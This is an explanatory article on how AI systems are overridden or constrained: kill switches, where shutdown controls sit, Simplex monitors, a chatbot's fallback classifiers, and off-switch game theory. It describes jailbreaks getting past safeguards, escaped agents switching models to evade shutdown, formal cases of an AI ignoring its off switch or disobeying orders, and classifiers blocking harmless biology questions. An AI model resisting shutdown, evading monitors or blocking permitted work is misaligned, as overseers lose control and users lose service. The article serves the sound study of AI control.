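# Methods for overriding or constraining an AI system's behaviour from outside

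## What it means to override an AI system

An override of an AI system is an intervention from outside that stops, replaces or reverses what the system is doing or has decided. For example, when a Tesla is steering itself under Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, and the driver takes hold of the wheel, the software disengages and the driver regains control. This override is a replacement, meaning that another controller acts in the system's place. The other controller need not be a person. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent" and does not specify who or what should be in charge.

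A constraint is a limit set in advance that holds without anyone stepping in. *AI Mode Switcher*, a design guide for software architects from Australia's science agency, CSIRO, describes one such limit, a built-in guard that lets the AI component run only under predefined conditions. Driving software that will not engage on a road its makers never prepared it for is also constrained. A constraint fails when its designers did not foresee the situation, while an override fails when nobody is watching or the person who can intervene hesitates.

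Delegated power is the authority of a named body to intervene only in stated ways and under stated conditions. A city traffic office would hold such a power if it could order self-driving cars off a street during a fire but could order nothing else. A shutdown order is a much larger exercise of authority, in which a public authority issues a binding instruction to take a model or service offline. Authority and technical means often belong to different people. An official with the right to stop a system may be unable to do so without an engineer who can switch it off but has no right to make that decision.

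For years these were mostly questions for engineers, but in 2026 governments took them up too. A US government order led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its Claude models offline, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes. A month later, in July, members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The popular term "kill switch" is loose, because people use it for both constraints and overrides.

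### Weights, hosted access and agents

What someone can override in an AI system depends first on who holds the system. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around a model, which is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

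Many frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, keep their models' weights private and sell hosted access. Customers type into an app or have their own programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for communication between programs. Either way, the model runs on machines that the provider controls, so the provider can refuse a request or slow it down, and a fix reaches every user at once.

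Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. No one can then recall it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts. Hosting sites can take the file down, which deters casual users, but copies on other machines keep working and the developer cannot make anyone install an update. The developer can easily switch off a hosted model but cannot switch off these copies, although the owner of each computer still can.

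An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. It opens files, acts on the web and sometimes hands work to other agents. It consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, stores its memory and carries out its actions. Stopping an agent can take more than ending a chatbot conversation, because the agent may leave a job half done, with messages sent and files changed, and someone then has to reverse what it did. CSIRO's guide provides for this with a fallback that returns the system to its state before the decision, though such a fallback cannot unsend an email. Agents are also behind much of the worry about loss-of-control incidents, in which a system acts outside its authorised limits and its operator does not, or cannot, stop it promptly.

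### The range of interventions

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) is an early catalogue of what a developer can do to a model it hosts once the model is in use. The measures range from banning a single user to destroying the model. O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to have the smaller measures ready so that they could act early, as a precaution, with less disruption. The scale below also includes measures taken by people other than the developer, and it ends with one that does not act on the system.

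| Intervention | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the behaviour | Another controller does the job | The driver takes the wheel |
| Shut down | The system stops for everyone | The developer withdraws a model from the market |
| Suspend | The system stops until a condition is met | No return to service before an independent review |
| Throttle | The system runs, but less or for fewer people | A cap on prompts per hour |
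| Disable one capability | One function goes and the rest stay | The model loses access to the web |
| Block one user | One person or group loses access | A ban on an account |
| Veto one decision | A person rejects a single output | The driver skips a route that the navigation proposes |
| Require a report | The operator must inform an outside body | A notice to a regulator after an incident |

This order is approximate. Replacement comes first because whoever intervenes has to do the system's work as well as prevent the harm, though a replacement can be as brief as a single turn of the wheel. Shutting the system down is easier for the person intervening, but it can make matters worse. ISO/IEC calls the proper goal a "safe state", meaning one without unwanted consequences or loss of control, and its specification counts uncertain states as unsafe. For example, a car is not in a safe state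 if its software shuts down at speed with nobody at the wheel.

Overrides also differ in what they switch off. Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, distinguishes a switch that cuts power to the chips, which ends the AI's decision-making, from one that cuts off the resources for carrying out its decisions, such as the motor that drives a car. Passengers in a Waymo robotaxi have neither switch, only a "Pull Aside" button that soon brings the car to a halt. Tao suggests that it may be better to keep the two switches separate for powerful or lethal systems under professional supervision, so that the people in charge can stop the AI's actions without ending its decision-making.

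Two invented scenarios from O'Brien and colleagues show how a developer might decide how severely to restrict a model. Narrow measures work only while someone can tell misuse from legitimate use. In the first scenario, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, and agents built on its model are then used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the cap for several months, exempting customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services. In the second, attackers find ways around a model's filters faster than the company can patch them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts too and withdraws the model altogether.

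Reporting an AI system does not change how it runs unless someone who reads the report has the power to intervene and uses it. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to report what the law calls critical safety incidents. Such a report gives officials information but does not by itself stop the model. The prospect of having to report may make a company more careful beforehand, but this influences the company rather than overriding the system.

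### Four questions

Four questions apply to any of these interventions, whether the instrument is a steering wheel or a government order.

When AI is part of ordinary business software, it can be unclear who has the power to override it, even within one contract. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the case in which either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might be the one to use the kill switch.

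To describe what an override can reach, ISO/IEC defines a control point as any part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, and the span of control as the set of those points available for a given purpose. A Waymo passenger has a very small span of control, while a data-centre operator has a large but crude one.

The time an override takes is measured from when the problem starts, so it includes the time needed to notice the problem, check it, decide what to do and find the person with the switch. Throwing the switch may be the shortest step.

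CSIRO's guide uses "contestability" for a user's ability to overrule the AI, but people also need a way to contest the override itself. A developer may want to challenge an order to withdraw a product, and so may customers who relied on the product. Someone who asked for an intervention and did not get one also has a complaint, and usually has fewer ways to pursue it.

### Where the switch sits

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes where such a switch can be placed. It borrows the idea from refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. For AI, it distinguishes several intervention levels, from the hardware up to the software through which a system acts. Each level has at least one intervention owner, who has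 technical control of the switch there and can carry out a shutdown order. The owner need not be the developer.

The lowest level of control is the hardware. Whoever controls it, which may be a cloud company renting machines to the developer, can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists finer controls at this level, such as limits on the connections between chips. At the network level, an operator can block a single IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, or cut the links between many machines. At the model service level, the host can restrict access through the API. One level further up, a provider can block particular harnesses.

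The user account is where an intervention can be targeted most precisely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. MuleSoft, which sells the product, claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

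Feldgoise and colleagues stress that every level has both targeted and broad options, and that the right one depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, blocking an address or an API account may be enough. An agent that has escaped its contained environment without its deployer's knowledge is harder to stop, and may require several broad switches at once, whose different owners have to coordinate. They say that before anyone issues an order, somebody has to work out where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The source of an escaped agent's activity may be impossible to identify.

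Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, is more pessimistic. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* (2026) he compares the model to an actor, who can be replaced by an understudy, and the harness to the stage and the script. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can connect to another company's, and a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code on machines anywhere in the world. He concludes that the only guaranteed switch is to shut down the whole internet. This seems right, at least for an agent whose location nobody knows, but few safety measures come with guarantees, and most operators know where their agents run. In the same article Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says that a shutdown at the scale of a building or a data centre "could be trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug. Nguyen's point is still a reason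 not to treat the model service as the only level that counts, because an agent that loses its model may carry on with another.

### Wrongful and missed overrides

A wrongful override makes the outcome worse than leaving the system alone would have. The other kind of error is a missed override, where intervention was needed but happened too late or not at all.

A wrongful override largely harms people who had built something on the system. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch triggered "too aggressively or without clear standards" could itself cause disruption and economic harm, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could cause deaths in some industries. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats this as a research problem because engineers lack good methods for taking a model down without taking down the services that depend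 on it. Tao cites fatal night-time crashes in California and Texas, with Autopilot on, as examples of missed overrides. The drivers could have overridden the system but failed to do so in time. Tao reasonably concludes that designers should improve the handover and that users need training, but this also means that the existence of a switch is, by itself, weak evidence of safety.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because somebody has to decide before the facts are in. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a system is about to do serious harm. Let *M* be the loss if it does and nobody intervenes, and *W* the loss from an intervention that turns out to have been unnecessary. Assume, generously, that a justified override works perfectly and costs nothing. Waiting then has an expected loss of *pM*, and acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*. Acting is better whenever

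*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a missed override would be 99 times as bad as a wrongful one, the threshold for overriding is a one in a hundred chance that the alarm is real. Someone who follows this rule through a run of alarms right at the threshold will be wrong 99 times for every time they are right. The policy is correct on these numbers, but it would be very hard to defend to customers. Raising the threshold would spare them most of the overrides caused by false alarms, but more real problems would go unstopped.

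Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and during a fast incident the override may then come too late. OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify an alert, according to Goryachev (2026) in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*. The company also said it was building towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment, where a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. Removing human verification would save most of the half hour, but any false alarm that passed the automatic checks would cause an outage. O'Brien and colleagues would use automatic triggers for rapid failures and leave the decision to people where it needs deliberation, which is sensible if someone can tell in advance which kind of failure to expect.

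The other remedy is to make *W* smaller. A throttle or a block on one account does less damage than a shutdown if it proves unnecessary, so weaker evidence can justify it. Fallback systems also reduce the damage from an unnecessary intervention. However, *W* grows as more people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues observed that few users had come to depend on either by then. They expected companies to become less willing to withdraw a model once other businesses had built on it.

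The two losses also fall on different people. A developer that shuts down its own model loses revenue and reputation at once and may fall behind a less cautious competitor, while much of the harm from a missed override may fall on strangers. The developer therefore has reason to wait longer than the formula recommends. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but who loses nothing when a company's customers go without service, has reason to act sooner than it recommends.

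## Replacing a system's action in aircraft and chatbots

In some overrides, designers choose the rule for intervening in advance and a machine applies it within a fraction of a second, so nobody has to make a decision at the time. This avoids waiting for someone to verify an alarm, and it prevents people with a stake in the outcome from delaying or rushing the intervention. It also makes the design harder, because the designers must know beforehand how to detect danger and how the machine should respond.

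### The Simplex design

The classic pattern for replacing a system's action is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. The best-known account of it is the computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

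Simplex lets engineers use a controller that is too complicated to verify, meaning that nobody can prove it will never issue a dangerous command. This advanced controller runs the machine most of the time, with a safe controller as backup. The safe controller does less but is simple enough to verify. A monitor, also verified, checks each command from the advanced controller and predicts the state the machine would be in afterwards. If the safe controller could still recover the machine from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise the safe controller takes over, and in some versions it hands control back once the danger has passed. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the safe controller only has to maintain or recover safety, so one that can only stop a car may be enough.

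*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting a list. One sorting program is slow but proven correct, and another is fast but unverified. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

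For most machines, nobody can establish in the moment that a steering command is the right one, so Sha's rule for them is less demanding. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. His example is the Boeing 777, which has modern flight control software as its normal controller and a secondary controller derived from the Boeing 747, whose control laws had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the older one can handle.

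*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safe controller both run correctly in every control cycle. If a fault in the operating system crashes either of them, the guarantee is lost. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, so the two need strict separation even when they share a computer.

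### When the monitor has to act

A monitor that waits for something to go wrong will usually act too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the safe controller can keep the machine in admissible states indefinitely. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 10 m away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot brake in time.

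Suppose this car can brake at 8 m/s² and the obstacle ahead does not move. Its stopping distance is

*v*² / 2*a* = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m.

A monitor that watched continuously could wait until the car was 25 m away. A real monitor checks at intervals, and the car keeps moving in between. With a check every 0.1 s, the car covers 2 m between checks at constant speed. If a check finds it 26 m from the obstacle and the monitor does nothing, the next check will find it at 24 m, when it can no longer stop. The monitor therefore has to brake whenever a check finds the car nearer than 27 m. With a check every 0.5 s the car covers 10 m between checks, and the trigger distance rises to 35 m. In general, for an interval *T* between checks,

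trigger distance = *v*² / 2*a* + *vT*.

The extra distance *vT* makes a crash less likely but causes needless overrides. Suppose the driving software would safely change lanes 30 m from the obstacle. The monitor with the 27 m trigger never interferes. The monitor with the 35 m trigger brakes hard needlessly if one of its checks falls between 35 m and 30 m, which happens on about half of all approaches.

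Uncertainty about the road widens the margin further. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet surface, it needs 50 m to stop, and a monitor designed for wet roads must act at 52 m even with the faster checks. On a dry road, that monitor would override the lane change every time. Faster checks and better information about the road let the designers narrow the margin safely, but when they lack either, they have to choose which error to make more often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the switching rule as the part that determines whether the whole architecture succeeds, because the rule has to be safe without giving up too much performance.

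### The F-16's ground collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA to prevent them. The software compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

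*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses this roll and pull as an example of a Simplex safety controller, with the pilot as the unverified controller. Sha counts human operators among the components whose correctness nobody can verify, and gives the example of a patient who controls their own morphine pump.

According to Lockheed Martin, the system starts its manoeuvre at the last instant when it can still prevent impact. Air Force Magazine reports that the first save came split seconds before a jet on a steep strafing attack would have hit the ground. The late trigger is also the main protection against nuisance activations, the aviation term for interventions the pilot did not need. A pilot on a strafing run dives towards the ground on purpose, so a system with a generous margin would ruin many attacks that were going well. As with the braking car, the trigger depends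 on what the machine would need in order to recover, so a late activation can still happen well above the ground. In two incidents in 2020 in which pilots had lost consciousness, the software engaged at about 2,600 feet and about 4,000 feet above the ground, as Popular Science reports.

The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with an override function. This is useful when the pilot can see something that is missing from the terrain data, but a disoriented pilot could also cancel a manoeuvre that would have saved them. The two pilots who lost consciousness in 2020 could not use the override at first, but both woke during the pull-up and helped to complete the recovery.

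The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to that count. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. This is strong evidence that automatic replacement works when the task is narrow, although a count of saves doesn't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily.

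### Shields for learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards and penalties to adjust its behaviour. This is dangerous when errors can destroy equipment or hurt people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, proposed adding a shield, a program that uses a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions are safe.

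A shield can constrain a learning agent by giving it a list of safe actions before it chooses, or override the agent after it chooses by replacing the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. The same safety rule can be enforced either way.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and in the other it avoids an adversary. The software generates the model of each world automatically and computes the shield once, before training. Agents with shields rarely broke the safety rule and reached high rewards early in training, while an agent without a shield broke the rule throughout. The shield against the adversary assumes the worst possible opponent, so the agent doesn't have to learn evasion by getting caught. The results are averages over only five runs per setting, and the worlds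 are simple enough for a program to describe completely.

Chance makes shields harder to design. On slippery ground, almost any step has a small chance of ending in the lava, so a shield that tolerated no risk would leave the agent with few legal moves. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that a classical shield never blocks an agent that already meets its safety rule, but that shields for settings with chance may block most actions. It offers several new shields with probabilistic guarantees. Some of these are still overly conservative, like the monitor that assumes a wet road, and the paper gives no algorithm for the most permissive of the safe shields.

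### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

Anthropic introduced automatic replacement in a widely used chatbot in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, shortly before a government order took the model offline for a time. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted partners because of its skill in cyberattacks and biology. The public version adds classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or building frontier models. They also look for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier detected any of these in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Developers using the API received a refusal with a stated reason unless they had opted in to the fallback.

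Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on both models, describes how the cyber monitor works. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. It sends anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic tested the monitor on attempts to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. The model had often done a fair amount of work before the flag, and nobody can calculate the last safe turn for stopping it in the way one can calculate the last safe point for braking.

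Having a weaker model answer a question does much less damage than refusing it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports how Fable 5 scored when the testing company Vals AI ran it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. Most people whose harmless chemistry question triggers a classifier will lose little, because the weaker model can answer it too.

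The loss is larger on difficult work. On Terminal-Bench, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5 fell back in 20.9% of trials and scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. These fallbacks erased about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Chance may explain part of this, but the classifiers may also have fired on the tasks where the extra capability mattered most.

It is hard to tell how many of these overrides were mistaken. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that figure counts correct and mistaken interventions together. The system card also gives a refusal rate of 0.01% for Fable 5 on harmless prompts sent through the API, but this presumably doesn't count harmless questions that Opus 4.8 answered instead. The intervention rate also varies widely between users. The company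 Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported them on about 35%.

The best evidence on wrongful overrides comes from Anthropic's later correction. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it had knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because catastrophic misuse would do far more harm than frustrating users. A retrained classifier then cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. If the new classifier still catches what it should, roughly 85% or more of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own revised standard. This shows how wide the original safety margin was, but it does not prove that the launch policy was wrong, since the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

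The margin also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic still deliberately kept a wider safety margin for cyber requests when it released Fable 5.1 in September, because the new model was better at such tasks. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, the less capable model that was by then the fallback for biology.

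People can contest a fallback only if they know about it. Anthropic first planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about frontier model development without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and made the intervention visible, as Willison (2026) noted two days after the launch. Users of the apps now see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they can switch back, turn off automatic switching or report a mistaken block. Switching back may achieve little, because the same text can trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also read files and search results, so words the user never typed can cause a block. For some categories, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any answer, which it says helps to disrupt coordinated attacks.

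The other risk is that the monitor fails to override when it should. Unlike an obstacle in the road, a person who wants help with a cyberattack will disguise the request. In a few hours, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked on single cyber questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task completed, but not reliably the whole of a long task. A public bounty programme on a similar set of safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. The safeguards were evidently hard to break, but the result depends on how skilled the participating attackers were.

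### A safe action and a monitor

Simplex needs a backup that is known to be safe, and Opus 4.8 is safe only in a loose sense, mainly because it is less capable. In Anthropic's tests, it produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 8.8% of trials, against 88.4% for Mythos 5. But on another test it reproduced 78.1% of known software vulnerabilities, close to the 83.8% for Mythos 5. An automated attacker got Opus 4.8, with its default safeguards, to complete 57% of a set of mostly simple offensive tasks, compared with 5% for Fable 5. The fallback gives a flagged user no more help than an older product already gave. This may be a reasonable aim, but it is weaker than a guarantee that the car stops.

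An unverified backup can still be acceptable if something checks it. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs. In their simulations, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards in a similar role, which can block a request that Fable 5 has already passed to it. The similarity is limited, because a program can calculate whether two aircraft are about to collide but not whether a paragraph of biology will help someone build a weapon.

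The facts that would settle this are often missing from the text. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Researchers also have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A drug developer and a poisoner might therefore ask the same question but intend to use the answer differently. The braking car's designers could calculate the margin from speed and friction, but in biology the margin has to cover uncertainty about people, which nobody can measure as well.

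Agents also often lack a safe action, since stopping an agent can leave a job half done. If a weaker model takes over while an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, the weaker model may not understand the work well enough to finish it. The monitor may also be wrong about the danger. Deleting a table could be a disaster or a step in the plan, depending on what the company wanted, and often only someone at the company will know.

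## People who overrule algorithms decision by decision

Software that cannot tell whether deleting a database table would be a disaster can stop and ask someone at the company. In many organisations, a program proposes a decision and a person approves or rejects it. This arrangement is more flexible than an automatic monitor because the person may know things that nobody wrote into a rule. Its value depends on how often the person is right and whether the system waits for an answer.

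### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a system built to serve a person should let that person switch it off. The paper responds to an old worry that a system with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

In the game, the system is considering a single action that is worth *U* to the person. *U* may be negative, and the system has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The system can act without asking, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the system off.

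If the system never asks, its best policy is to act when the expected value of *U*, written E[*U*], is positive and to switch itself off when it is negative. That policy is worth max(E[*U*], 0). If the system instead waits for a person who judges perfectly and allows the action only when *U* is positive, the outcome is worth *U* when the action is allowed and 0 when it isn't, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

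Whatever value *U* takes, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least E[*U*] and at least 0, which gives

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Waiting for a perfect judge to decide is strictly better whenever the action could turn out well or badly, because the judge knows which it will be, while the system has to choose based on the average outcome.

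Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the judge blocks every loss.

Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the person gives the wrong answer, whichever answer is right. They then allow a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

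7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*.

Waiting for the person's decision is worth more than acting, which is worth 1, as long as the person's probability of error, *e*, is below 6/13, or about 0.46. Even someone only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore worth asking. If engineers improve the system until its proposed action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so the threshold falls to about 0.095. Asking a person who is wrong one time in five would greatly improve the first system's results but worsen the second's.

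Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In their view, nobody should give a passenger that young an easy way to turn the car off. Their model of human error is more favourable to human oversight than a constant error rate *e*. It assumes that people mostly err when little is at stake, so a person who avoids disastrous mistakes is a more valuable overseer than their error rate suggests.

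In the paper's simulations, making the system less sure of what people want strengthened its incentive to wait and defer to them, but past a certain point it also reduced the value that the system produced. The loss was steeper when the system had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for anyone who wants to supervise a general-purpose agent this way.

### When the system is wrong, or the person is

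The inequality assumes that the system has correct beliefs about what the person might value. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built examples where a programming error breaks this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In one example, the system's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A risky action is really worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, but the faulty system calculates its value as 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe alternative's value of 1, so nothing the person says can change the system's choice.

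The faulty system encounters the bad half of cases 5% of the time overall, which reduces the person's average payoff by 2.5. The most anyone can win in this game is 2, so the person's expected payoff is negative whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it.

Carey then hard-coded the system to shut down on command regardless of what it calculates, which raises the person's expected gain to 0.9. But if the system can take a route on which the person never gets to press the switch, the faulty version takes it and the losses return. Rewarding the system for shutting down is also unreliable. A large reward leads a properly working system to shut down too, while a reward that only compensates for the lost opportunity fails if dismantling the switch brings even a slight benefit.

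Carey would rather have shutdown depend on one small verified module than on everything the system believes being correct. The Simplex architecture is based on the same idea, and I think any sensible engineer would accept it for an off switch, which people need most when something else has already gone wrong.

Hard-coded obedience also has a drawback, because people give bad orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate. If the second robot's model of the person is right, it never does worse on average, and it does better whenever the person sometimes errs, because the obedient robot can't do better than its orders. In simulations, the second robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that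 were best for the person.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. The robot then disobeys more often than it should, and may do worse than the blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now. They would have a car defer to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but would not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

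A third complication is that the person and the system may know different things. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a woman wants an assistant program to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on only one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant can tell which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

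| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the woman should refuse on version 1.0, where agreeing would lose 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it would gain 2 on average. Over the four equally likely cases, this policy has an average value of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the old code can at worst fail harmlessly. This is the best policy, and it bypasses the woman half the time even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant aims only to help her.

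The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial disclosure is less predictable. In some games, the best policy has the system defer less often when the person gets a bit more information or the two can exchange a short message. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a few details to an approval request will make asking the better policy.

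### Judges and risk scores

Some of the most careful measurements of how well people overrule software come from bail courts in the United States. In many of these courts, the judge sees a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, along with a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

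*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges went against the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

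The researchers could not directly measure whether these overrides helped, because when a judge detains someone, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released. But the court's rota assigns defendants to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use outcomes from more lenient judges to estimate the missing ones. Some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases provide a nearly complete record of how that group behaves when released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to the point where a judge would release the whole group, and repeated this for a series of cutoffs to estimate the misconduct that the algorithm would have produced at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone did not make a judge look worse.

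On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges also did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random, though the standard error was 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed a court date or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if everyone had been released. If that estimate is right, the detained defendants were on average lower risk than the released ones.

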